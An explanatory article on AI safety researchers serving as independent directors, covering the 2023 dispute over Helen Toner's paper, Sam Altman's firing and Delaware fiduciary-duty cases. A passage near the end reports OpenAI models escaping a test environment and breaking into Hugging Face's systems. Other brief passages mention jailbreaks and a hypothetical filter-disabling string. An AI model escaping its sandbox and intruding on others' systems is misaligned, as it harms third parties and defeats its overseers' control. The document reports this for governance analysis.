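# Independent directors who are also researchers: when to raise criticism of the company privately before publishing it

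## Independent directors, researchers and what "raising it privately" can mean

An independent director is a board member who does not work for the company and has no ties to it that would compromise their judgement. Companies usually choose executives, lawyers and investors, but a few AI companies have also appointed working AI safety or policy researchers, who may keep publishing while they serve. One of these researchers may eventually draft a paper that criticises the company. Colleagues will probably tell them to raise the criticism privately first. That advice is unclear, because "privately" can mean anything from a phone call the day before publication to a promise never to publish.

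The best-known examples of researchers serving as independent directors come from OpenAI. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, was on its board when she published a paper criticizing the company in October 2023. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board in August 2024 and chairs its safety committee. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), joined in September 2026.

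### What a board does, and who counts as independent

Delaware law governs the duties of OpenAI's directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Board of directors* section, a company's business is run "by or under the direction of" its board. In a sizeable company, managers nearly always run the business under the board's direction. They train the models, set launch dates and write the press releases. The board settles long-term strategy, hires and fires the top executives, and depends on those executives for most of what it knows. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that directors have to rely on subordinates but should read what management gives them critically.

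At an AI company this is hard to do without technical knowledge. A chief executive who tells the board that a new model is safe to release is making a technical claim, and a board of bankers and lawyers has few ways to check it. OpenAI (2024) gave expertise as its reason for appointing Kolter, whom it called "an invaluable technical director". Two years later the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, went further in its announcement about Christiano. It described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and wanted "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The Foundation was asking for a check on management, and that check has some force because the challengers belong to the body that can dismiss the chief executive.

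A company also gains credibility when a well-known safety researcher joins its board. Christiano seems to have anticipated this. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge every AI developer by behaviour they can verify from outside.

Researchers remain a minority on these boards. Two months before Christiano arrived, OpenAI gave board seats to the heads of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

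Whether any of these people count as independent depends on their ties to the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement with OpenAI under which the state did not object to the company's restructuring, requires a majority of the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company to be independent. It defines independent directors as those who are neither employees nor managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The New York Stock Exchange has a similar rule for the companies it lists. According to Sidley's *Variations in Director Independence Standards* (2024), a director counts as independent only if the board affirmatively determines that the director has "no material relationship" with the company, either directly or through another organisation.

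Under both rules, the board itself decides. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, has asked the company to disclose which directors it treats as independent and what standard it uses. The group pointed out that Vélez and Vince both run firms that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website.

None of these tests concerns opinions, so a director who agrees with the chief executive about everything can pass them all, and a fierce critic can fail because of a consulting contract. Independence doesn't give a director the right to publish. It means that, unlike an employee, they have no boss inside the company whose permission they need, but they are still constrained, chiefly by a duty.

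### Fiduciary duty and three kinds of company

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for the benefit of another, here the company or its charitable mission. For directors, its two main parts are the duties of loyalty and care. The duty of loyalty requires directors to put those interests ahead of their own and act in good faith. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and decide with reasonable attention.

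Those interests depend on the kind of company. For an ordinary company, the legal guide *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) calls it a basic principle of Delaware law that directors, not stockholders, manage the business, and that they do so in the stockholders' best interests. Directors can consider employees, customers or the public only to the extent that this also benefits the stockholders financially.

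A public benefit corporation also exists to make a profit, but it names at least one public benefit in its charter, the founding document it files with the state. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter.

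In July 2026, a Delaware judge dismissed a suit over a rescue loan to MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that helps international students pay for their studies. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes the case. MPower was short of cash, and the loan allowed two lenders to raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued, saying the directors had not looked hard enough for a better deal. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must follow a process reasonably designed to get stockholders the best price. The judge held that this rule cannot apply to directors who are legally required to balance price against other considerations.

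Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation with an unusual way of choosing its board. Stockholders elect some of the directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, picks the others. According to Anthropic, the directors picked by the Trust are now a majority.

The third arrangement is a nonprofit that controls a company. A nonprofit has no stockholders, so its directors serve its mission. At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and both have the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26% when the restructuring closed in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft's. The Foundation's control comes from special voting rights rather than the size of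 its stake. These rights let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace them at any time.

Two features of this structure matter to a researcher with a complaint. First, on safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI agreed to this with the California Attorney General. Second, the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require the company to reduce a risk, and can even halt a model's release. Kolter chairs the committee and Christiano is a member. Both sit only on the Foundation's board and attend OpenAI Group's meetings as non-voting observers. Most of their colleagues sit on both boards, so a private warning to either board reaches nearly the same people.

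The kind of company also affects how public criticism looks. Publishing a report that drives away customers can seem plainly disloyal when the author sits on an ordinary board, but a director of a nonprofit with a safety mission can at least argue that publishing it was part of the job.

### Four things "privately" can mean

In a hypothetical case, a computer scientist on the board of an AI company has drafted a report on how the industry tests its models before release. In one chapter she criticizes her own company, writing that it gave outside testers four days with its newest model and launched the model before they had delivered their results. The chair of the board hears about the draft and asks her to "raise it privately first". He could mean any of four things.

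He may only want notice, in which case she tells the board that the report will appear in two weeks and that it criticises the release testing, and she may describe the finding about the four days. The company can prepare a reply or fix the problem before the report comes out, but it has no say over the text or the date.

If he wants comment, she sends the chapter itself and invites corrections. Suppose the head of testing replies that the testers had six days and attaches the access logs. She corrects the number. He also asks her to remove the word "inadequate", but she leaves it in because she still thinks six days is too few. Comment gives the company a chance to show that she is wrong, but she can refuse the changes it requests, and the report appears either way.

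Requiring approval lets the company decide what is published. The general counsel, who may have worked on the early launch, can strike the passage about it from the chapter, and the report then appears without that passage or not at all. This is an odd position for a director, since the managers she oversees would be deciding what she may publish about them.

Raising the criticism only in private means publishing no report, or at least no chapter on her company. She writes a memo to the board's safety committee, which takes it up with management. The testing may well improve, but customers, regulators and other researchers never learn that anything was wrong with it.

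It is easy to confuse these. A chair who asks for "a chance to look at it" is probably asking to comment, but if he then objects and expects the objection to settle the matter, he is treating comment as approval. Lawyers who draft carefully keep the terms separate. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its stated mission, so the Foundation can stop a change by withholding approval. The Foundation must give the Attorney General 21 days' written notice before it consents to such a change, which gives the Attorney General time to decide whether to act.

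Companies do sometimes require approval of AI research before publication, though the clearest example involves an outside tester rather than a director. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement. METR stated at the top of its report that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. After METR's earlier report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR said that the material removed from it included details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said that none of the removals had affected the conclusions or the tone.

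That is somewhat reassuring, but readers have to take METR's word for it, and would have to even if the cuts had been worse. Sato also thought the review reasonable because the report was public and METR did not intend it as robust, formal oversight. A researcher-director could not easily say the same, because a director's job is to oversee the company.

A review can protect confidential material and still show readers where it affected the conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed a risk report by Anthropic, drew on a version of that report with five passages the public had not seen and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had informed a conclusion.

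Criticism raised only in private leaves fewer traces, but one example emerged in court. Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI that the SSC had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, and that nobody had pushed back. So a private objection from inside a board can work, and it can hold up a launch, which an outside researcher's paper cannot do directly. Not For Private Gain welcomed the testimony but noted that the public still lacks details about when and why the committee stepped in, so outsiders cannot tell whether two delays were too few.

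### Three kinds of criticism

What it makes sense to ask of an author also depends on what she has found. Suppose the invented report contains three complaints. An appendix gives a string of text that switches off the model's safety filter. The main chapter describes the rushed testing. The conclusion argues that governments should set a minimum testing period, because companies in a race will not set one themselves.

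The string of text is a technical flaw that attackers could use. Kolter's team did similar research in 2023, before he joined the board, showing that an automated search could find ways around the safeguards of existing language models. Publishing a working attack helps attackers at least as much as the engineers who have to stop them. This is a good reason to tell the company first, but secrecy loses most of its value once the company has fixed the flaw. Security researchers therefore use a practice called coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately and publish after a fixed period.

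The chapter on testing reports a finding about the company's safety process that would be of little use to an attacker, so the case for secrecy is much weaker. But the company knows things about its own process that the author may not, and she may have got it wrong. Not For Private Gain similarly criticized OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model is safe to release. OpenAI had committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year and updating it if necessary, and the group objected that the text was 17 months old and did not reflect the company's new structure. The document's age is a matter of record, but it does not prove that OpenAI skipped the review, because the company could have reviewed the text and left it unchanged. Asking the company for comment is a good way to catch gaps like that, but it also gives the company a reason to stall, which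 matters more when people are already using the product.

The recommendation to governments is a policy judgement that rests on public facts. Christiano published a judgement of this kind on the day he announced that he was joining the board. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called the numbers subjective beliefs and not the output of a model. A company can disagree with a statement like this, but it has no flaw to patch or access log to send in response. Warning the board before publication spares it a surprise and may start a useful argument, but a longer delay would probably achieve little.

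Real drafts mix the three, and the line between the second and third can depend on where the author got her facts. If the testers have said publicly that they had four days, any academic could have written the chapter on testing. If she knows it from a paper that management sent to the board, the chapter discloses something she learned as a director.

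## The 2023 dispute over Helen Toner's paper

Helen Toner's criticism of OpenAI took up a few passages of a paper that was mostly about governments. She had joined the board in September 2021 while working at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI knew she was a researcher, as its announcement of her appointment mentioned her job at CSET and credited her with "deep expertise in AI policy" (OpenAI, 2021).

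In October 2023, CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. On 17 November, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost her board seat.

The directors who fired Altman deny that the quarrel over Toner's published criticism of the company led to his firing, although the dates fit that explanation. Much of what the public knows about the quarrel comes from unnamed people, some of whom had taken sides.

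### What the paper was about

*Decoding Intentions* is about how a government or a company can get others to believe what it says about its plans for AI. Dewey Murdick, CSET's director, told Axios (2023) that a company that says "trust me" has a credibility problem if it loses nothing by saying so. *Decoding Intentions* recommends costly signals, which are statements or actions that will make the sender lose something if they back down. The loss can be political, reputational or monetary, according to CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*.

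The authors describe four kinds of costly signal:

- Tying hands means making a commitment in front of an audience, such as a public promise to test AI models. Breaking it would be embarrassing.
- Sunk costs come at the start. A state that builds an expensive testing centre has already spent the money.
- Installment costs fall due later, as when a country agrees to years of checks on how it uses its AI chips.
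- Reducible costs also come up front, but the sender can offset them over time. Investment in models that people can interpret more easily is one example.

Murdick gave another example of a costly signal in the same interview. Altman had often told governments that they could take comfort from OpenAI's structure because the board could fire him. Axios published the interview ten days after the board had tried to use that power.

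The paper applies the idea in three case studies. The first covers military AI and autonomous weapons, and the second covers the US government's promotion of "democratic AI", meaning AI that respects human rights and civil liberties. The third covers how companies release large language models, and includes OpenAI.

### What it said about OpenAI and Anthropic

"Decoding Intentions" used one example from each company. OpenAI's was the "system card" for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks and the company's safety work on them. Anthropic's was its decision to delay the release of its chatbot, Claude. The paper introduced both as cases of companies "going beyond public statements" to show that they meant to develop AI responsibly, so it gave OpenAI some credit at the outset. It also said that researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks had liked the system card.

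"Decoding Intentions" said that the GPT-4 system card had worked less well as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because ChatGPT, released four months earlier as a "research preview", had overshadowed it. According to the paper, ChatGPT's launch created a sense of urgency at the big technology companies, which tried to speed up their safety and ethics reviews or get around them. Google set up a "green lane" to release products faster. The paper called this "strikingly similar" to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. It also mentioned complaints about copyright, data labellers' working conditions, and "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting past a model's safety controls.

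Toner and her co-authors judged Anthropic more favorably than OpenAI because Anthropic had held Claude back until another company released a similarly capable product. They thought this showed that Anthropic was willing to lose revenue to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused. They wrote that its motive was to promote industry norms, not to win a larger share of the market later. This is a generous reading, since a company can have several reasons for holding back a product and outsiders can't easily tell which was decisive.

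The criticism of OpenAI was mild by the standards of policy research, but a journalist could fairly summarise it as "OpenAI director says rival behaved better", and Futurism roughly did. It described the paper as seeming to criticise OpenAI's safety protocols while praising those of Anthropic, which disgruntled former OpenAI employees had founded.

The passages concern public events, and nothing in them would help an attacker or appears to come from the boardroom. In one place, Toner and her co-authors even seem to be guessing about OpenAI. They wrote that an earlier model's wide circulation was "presumably" why the company had not felt the need to perform or publish such detailed safety testing for ChatGPT. As a director, Toner could have asked the company, but perhaps she was deliberately keeping to what an outsider could know, or perhaps a co-author wrote the sentence. She may also not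 have known the answer. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), covering the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI for The Verge, reported her testimony that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter.

### Altman's complaint and Toner's answer

The paper was public by 26 October, when CSET (2023) listed it among the new reports in its newsletter. Altman met Toner to discuss it in the weeks before the board fired him.

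The New York Times revealed the dispute in November 2023. As The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* noted, the Times had obtained an email in which Altman described the meeting to colleagues. Altman wrote that he had reprimanded Toner. He considered the paper dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, was investigating OpenAI. He added, "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

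Altman was right that a director's criticism carries weight. If a director of OpenAI says that ChatGPT's launch set off a race, readers may assume that she has inside knowledge, even if, like Toner, she used only public facts. They would take the same claim from an outside academic as an opinion. It is harder to judge whether the FTC investigation strengthened his complaint.

"Reprimanded" is an odd word for a chief executive's criticism of a director, because the directors supervise him. Altman was entitled to tell Toner that she had hurt the company and to raise the matter with the rest of the board.

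Toner defended the paper as academic work on how the public can judge the intentions of the countries and companies that develop AI. People familiar with the matter later told reporters that she had also expressed some regret to the board. She said she wished she had phrased things better, and that she had been writing for academics and had not expected a wider audience. Some executives replied that everything about OpenAI ends up in the press. The New Yorker also reported that she apologised to the board for not anticipating how people might perceive the paper.

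These accounts of her apology come from unnamed sources but agree with each other. They describe her apologizing for the wording and for failing to foresee the reaction. She does not take back the comparison with Anthropic in any of them.

Neither the press reports nor the coverage of the trial establishes whether the board knew about the paper, or whether anyone at OpenAI saw a draft, before CSET published it. If Toner didn't expect readers outside academia, she may have seen no reason to warn her colleagues, but that is a guess. The gap matters because commentators could easily cite the case as an example of a director who went public without going to the board first. She may have done that, or she may have mentioned the paper to a colleague who didn't think it important either.

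### The attempt to remove her

OpenAI's board had six members that autumn. Altman was the company's chief executive, Greg Brockman its president and Ilya Sutskever its chief scientist. The other three, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, did not work for the company. If Toner had left without a replacement, the three executives would have had a majority. Altman could not remove her without the agreement of other directors.

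A person involved in the conversations told the Times that senior OpenAI leaders, including Sutskever, discussed whether to remove Toner. In December 2023 Charles Duhigg of The New Yorker published a more damaging account, in which Altman approached directors individually about replacing her. Duhigg wrote that when they compared notes, some felt he had misrepresented them as supporting the idea. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Duhigg's source said Altman had pitted directors against each other to force her out.

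At first the public knew of this accusation only from anonymous sources. Toner made it openly in a podcast interview in May 2024, and a version came out under oath at the Musk trial two years later. Field and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, summarised testimony that seems to come from Toner's video deposition. According to that testimony, Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner resign over the paper, but the director said she had never suggested it. The summary doesn't name her, but McCauley was the only other woman on the board at the time.

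Sworn testimony is better evidence than an anonymous quotation, because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. But if the account was Toner's, it was second-hand on the main point. Only Altman and Sutskever know what Altman said to Sutskever, and Sutskever was not neutral, since he had written a memo to the board that year accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

Altman's side accepts that he tried to remove Toner but disputes that he was dishonest with the other directors while doing it. A person familiar with his perspective told Duhigg that Altman accepted he had been "ham-fisted" in how he tried to get a director removed, but that he had not tried to manipulate the board. Testifying in May 2026, Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

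Altman may have misunderstood McCauley. She could have told him that the paper was a mistake, and he could have heard more agreement than she meant to give. Still, it would be strange to mistake that for a statement that Toner should resign.

### Did the paper lead to the firing?

Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported on a podcast interview in which Toner said the press had "way overplayed" the paper. She said the real problem was that Altman lied to other directors after it came out, to push her off the board. By then, in late October, they were already talking seriously about firing him.

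Her testimony two years later was similar. She said the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior", "so no one single cause". Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that she described problems with Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and traced the decision to a conversation in which Sutskever confided his concerns. Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written the memo. He also said he later signed a letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

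The directors had other grievances, most of them older than the paper. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, describes one from the winter of 2022. Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Another grievance concerned a startup fund that carried OpenAI's name. Field and Lopatto's summary of the testimony gives Altman's lack of candour about his interest in that fund as the primary reason for his removal, and the dispute over the paper as an additional one. Altman testified that he had held a formal role in the fund temporarily, for tax reasons, and never received any money from it (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

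Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) quotes Toner as saying that she "was used to" the board not being told things. Shivon Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out but left before the board fired Altman, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. She is not an impartial witness, as she is the mother of four of Musk's children. But her account of ChatGPT agrees with Toner's, and she sent Altman a message of support after he was fired.

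McCauley's video deposition focused on Altman's general conduct. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she described "repeated crisis events" and said she had heard that other people at the company were copying his dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

The former directors gave consistent accounts, but they had a reason to play down the paper, because firing a chief executive after he objects to a director's article looks petty in a way that firing him for lying does not. Toner also had a personal stake, because she voted to remove Altman within weeks of his trying to remove her. But her vote alone could not have removed him. McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever also voted to fire him, and none of them had written the paper.

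While Altman was out, the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and making Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI. Toner testified at the trial that she had thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The discussion is weak evidence of what she intended when she wrote about Claude, because it came after the firing, when OpenAI was at risk of falling apart and the directors were running out of choices. Still, it will look suspicious to anyone who already believed that her paper favoured a competitor.

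Sutskever's deposition suggests the paper played a smaller role. He said he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. That time came after several directors left in 2023, and the opportunity might have been lost if Altman had removed Toner. So the paper probably mattered more because it gave Altman a reason to try to remove her than because of its comments about ChatGPT. His attempt gave the other directors a new example of the behaviour they were already discussing, and perhaps a reason to hurry.

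The trial did not settle any of this, because Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, not that Altman had mistreated Toner. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

### The WilmerHale review and the exchange in The Economist

After Altman returned, a committee of two new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The directors were Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who now chaired the board, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings.

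WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman, and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner had likewise said after stepping down that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

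The summary criticised the old board for acting in a hurry and not giving Altman a chance to respond. Testimony at the trial supports this. In her deposition, Toner discussed how neither Altman nor Brockman got to tell his side before the board acted. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had raised her own complaints about Altman, yet she testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

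OpenAI released only a summary of WilmerHale's findings, so outsiders can't tell what the firm thought of the paper or whose account of McCauley it believed. Zilis complained in court that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

The argument resumed in The Economist in May 2024. Toner and McCauley wrote that their experience at OpenAI showed why AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. Taylor and Summers replied a few days later that they did not accept the former directors' claims about what had happened. They pointed out that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that any safety concern required replacing Altman. They also said that in six months of almost daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming".

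This is useful evidence about how Altman treated his new board, but much weaker evidence about October 2023, when neither Taylor nor Summers was a director. A finding that safety worries did not cause Altman's firing also doesn't address Toner's complaint that he had lied to her colleagues to get her off the board.

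## What directors owe, and to whom

A director can harm a company without breaching any duty to it, so Altman's complaint that Toner's paper was dangerous to OpenAI doesn't by itself show that she breached one. Delaware's courts have had to work out when harming a company is also a breach. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so those courts' decisions matter to a researcher on either board.

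In *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael*, the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about companies, declined to treat a director's attack on management in front of the investors as disloyal (Noble, 2012). Noble, the judge, did so despite quoting earlier rulings that a director must "refrain from any conduct that would harm the corporation". Taken literally, that would forbid most published criticism, since most of it does the company some harm.

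### How courts apply care and loyalty

The duties of care and loyalty don't require directors to be right. H2O's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, an online casebook for law students, distinguishes what the duties require of directors from the test a court applies in a lawsuit. If the directors were independent and had nothing personal to gain from the decision, the court applies the business judgment rule, which means it presumes they acted in good faith and on adequate information and won't replace their judgement with its own. So a board that hears the evidence on a new model, debates it and approves a launch that goes badly will usually win if it is sued. The court examines the decision more closely when directors had a conflict of interest.

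The rule protects board decisions. A director who publishes a paper on her own initiative isn't deciding anything for the company, so she probably can't count on the same deference. She does have one advantage, because Noble presumed that a director acts with care and loyalty and left the company to prove otherwise.

### Overseeing safety

Directors can also breach their duties by doing nothing. The leading modern example concerns ice cream.

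In early 2015 Blue Bell Creameries had an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that can cause food poisoning, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, shut down production at every plant and laid off over a third of its workers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. It then needed rescue financing that heavily diluted the existing stockholders (Mondaq), so they lost money as well.

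Jack Marchand, a stockholder in Blue Bell Creameries, sued the company's directors. According to VanHofwegen's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, he alleged that management had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak and that none had reached the board. The minutes of that year's board meetings did not mention the reports. Willkie's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand* (2019) lists the board's lack of a food safety committee among the key allegations.

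A lower court dismissed the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived it in June 2019. The court relied on a duty to monitor that goes back to *Caremark*, a 1996 case. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that tells them about the company's most serious risks, and they must not ignore the warnings it produces. Food safety was "mission critical" for an ice cream maker, so a board with no system for monitoring it could be in breach. In *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, Atkins and Lockwood place this failure under the duty of loyalty, which is a more serious charge than a breach of the duty of care.

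The ruling let Marchand's suit go ahead but did not find the directors liable. Plaintiffs rarely get that far. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats the courts' description of a Caremark claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". The plaintiff has to show bad faith. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains that this means the directors knew they were not doing their jobs or ignored red flags. A board that watches carefully but still misses something is therefore fairly safe.

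Model safety is arguably to an AI developer what food safety was to Blue Bell. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain lists the earlier warnings. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cyber evaluations. Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the SSC, the Foundation's safety committee, about the earlier failures. If nobody did, a court following Marchand would ask what system the directors had set up to learn of such failures, though the lack of a report would be far from proof of bad faith.

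The oversight duty gives a researcher-director a reason to speak inside the company. If she finds that the tests are worthless and doesn't tell her fellow directors, she is in a worse position than a banker on the board who never understood the tests, because she saw the red flag. The duty doesn't require her to publish, and publishing wouldn't satisfy it, because the board would then learn of the defect only by chance.

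### Candour towards the other directors

Directors also owe each other candour about information that matters to a decision the board is making. Two cases, both about money, illustrate this duty.

*HMG/Courtland Properties, Inc. v. Gray* (Strine, 1999) dealt with a property company that sold stakes in its buildings to one of its directors, Norman Fieber. The board knew that Fieber was buying, but not that Lee Gray, the director who led the negotiations for the company, also had an interest on the buying side. An appraiser had valued one of the properties at $391,000 with its existing lease and $711,800 without it. Gray told his colleagues that Fieber was a tough negotiator and recommended a deal that valued the property at $350,000, and they took his advice. The company learned of Gray's interest by chance a decade later, and Strine found that both men had breached their duties of loyalty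 and care and defrauded the company.

Fieber had properly disclosed his own interest but was still liable for keeping quiet about Gray's. A director's duty of candour can therefore cover facts about other people.

The Delaware Supreme Court returned to the subject in 2020, in *City of Fort Myers v. Haley*. Investors in Towers Watson, a consulting firm, alleged that its chief executive had negotiated a poor merger while discussing a lucrative pay package at the merged company, and had not told his board about the pay proposal. The court let the claim proceed by four votes to one, holding that the board would have found the conflict material, meaning important enough to bear on its decision. The dissenting judge thought the directors already knew he would probably get a raise, and that the details of a secret presentation about it were not material (Sherry, 2020, *CEO sold out shareholders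 for higher post-merger comp, plaintiffs alleged*).

The reasoning about pay packages also applies to safety defects. Suppose a researcher-director discovers on Monday that a new model drops its safeguards when users write to it in Welsh, and the board votes on the release on Thursday. She has to tell the other directors before they vote, because they don't know about the defect and can't sensibly decide without that information. Saving it for a paper in the spring would plainly be a failure of candour.

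It is harder to say whether she must share an opinion drawn from public facts, such as Toner's view that ChatGPT's launch had weakened OpenAI's signal about safety. The other directors could read the same news and form their own views. This is similar to the dissent's point in Haley that there is little to disclose when colleagues already know the substance. But the majority thought rough knowledge was not enough, and that should worry an expert. In the earlier hypothetical case, every director might know that outside testers had six days with the new model, while only the computer scientist knows that such tests need a month to be useful. If the board is about to set the testing period for the next model, it needs her opinion, and she should give it. If no decision on the agenda depends on her opinion, candour probably doesn't oblige her to share it or to mention that she is writing it up.

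It is uncertain how much a director must tell the other directors. After *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley*, the law firm Morris James noted that courts have given less guidance on what directors must disclose to each other than on what they must disclose to stockholders, because such cases don't often arise. The teaching notes in H2O's *Haley* (2025) include the question of whether a director should have to volunteer what she knows.

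Sometimes a director should disclose the paper itself. Suppose the board is about to approve a sale of shares, and one director knows that her critical report will appear the following week. Every fact in the report may be public, but its publication date isn't, and the other directors might want to change the timetable or warn the buyers. She should tell them the report is coming even if she has nothing new to tell them about safety.

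A director's duty of candour requires only that the board have the information when it decides. Once she has told her colleagues, the duty gives them no right to edit or stop her report, although confidentiality may limit what she can put in it.

### Criticism and sabotage

Noble's 2012 decision involves a situation closer to that of a director who publicly criticises her own company. The court later vacated the decision, which weakens it as precedent, but the reasoning is still worth following.

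Shocking Technologies was a San Jose start-up that made materials to protect electronics from static discharge. It had almost no revenue and was running out of cash. Simon Michael, an investor with a board seat, objected when the chief executive asked for 1.25 million stock options, double the previous year's award. He also thought the chief executive dominated the board, and he wanted another seat for investors like himself. The other directors took this badly, and one sent him an email full of profanity.

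Michael then called a special meeting of stockholders in November 2011 and told them that the board lacked independence and that nobody was holding management to account. Around the same time he talked to Paul Dickinson of Littelfuse, the only outside investor likely to put in more money. He urged Dickinson to use his leverage to get better terms and told him that the company had no other investor to turn to, which Michael knew only because he was a director. Michael hoped that a shortage of cash would force the chief executive to give in, but Littelfuse still invested $3 million.

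Noble held that Michael had been disloyal in his dealings with Dickinson because he had tried to cut off money the company needed to survive and had given confidential information to the other side in a negotiation. Michael said he was accepting short-term pain for long-term gain. Noble agreed that a loyal director can sometimes do that, but not by risking the company's existence.

Noble did not, however, count the speech to stockholders as a breach, though it may well have cost the company money. Littelfuse had been considering a further investment of perhaps $10 million to $15 million and dropped the idea after the meeting, where Dickinson decided that Michael was a "distraction". Noble accepted that dissent discourages investors. But he called the speech the kind of debate that courts are "ill-equipped to referee", even if Michael had got things wrong, and wrote that a majority of directors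 "may not muzzle a minority board member" merely because they dislike what she says. He added that criticising the majority's conduct isn't necessarily the same as criticising the company and its mission.

So a criticism isn't disloyal just because it harms the company, but how the director causes that harm matters a great deal. Good intentions don't excuse improper means. Noble doubted that it would have mattered if Michael had been completely altruistic, because the law presumes that people intend the natural consequences of what they do. A researcher who sincerely wants safer AI still starts to look like Michael if she holds back a report until the night before a rescue financing closes so that the chief executive has to accept her demands, even if every sentence in the report is true and already public.

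The case gives a researcher only limited reassurance. Noble spoke of a dissenting director's freedom to share her concerns "with other shareholders", who own the company and vote on its directors. He didn't consider a paper that anyone can download, including customers and competitors. However, Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains A Director's Duty Of Loyalty* pointed out that the information Michael leaked was not about any wrongdoing, so the decision is a poor guide for a director who reveals wrongdoing.

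Although Michael lost, Noble awarded no damages, because Michael's disloyal acts had done little or no measurable harm. Noble also refused to make Michael pay the company's legal fees, partly because he thought a majority could use the threat of such fees to frighten an "inconvenient and annoying director" into silence.

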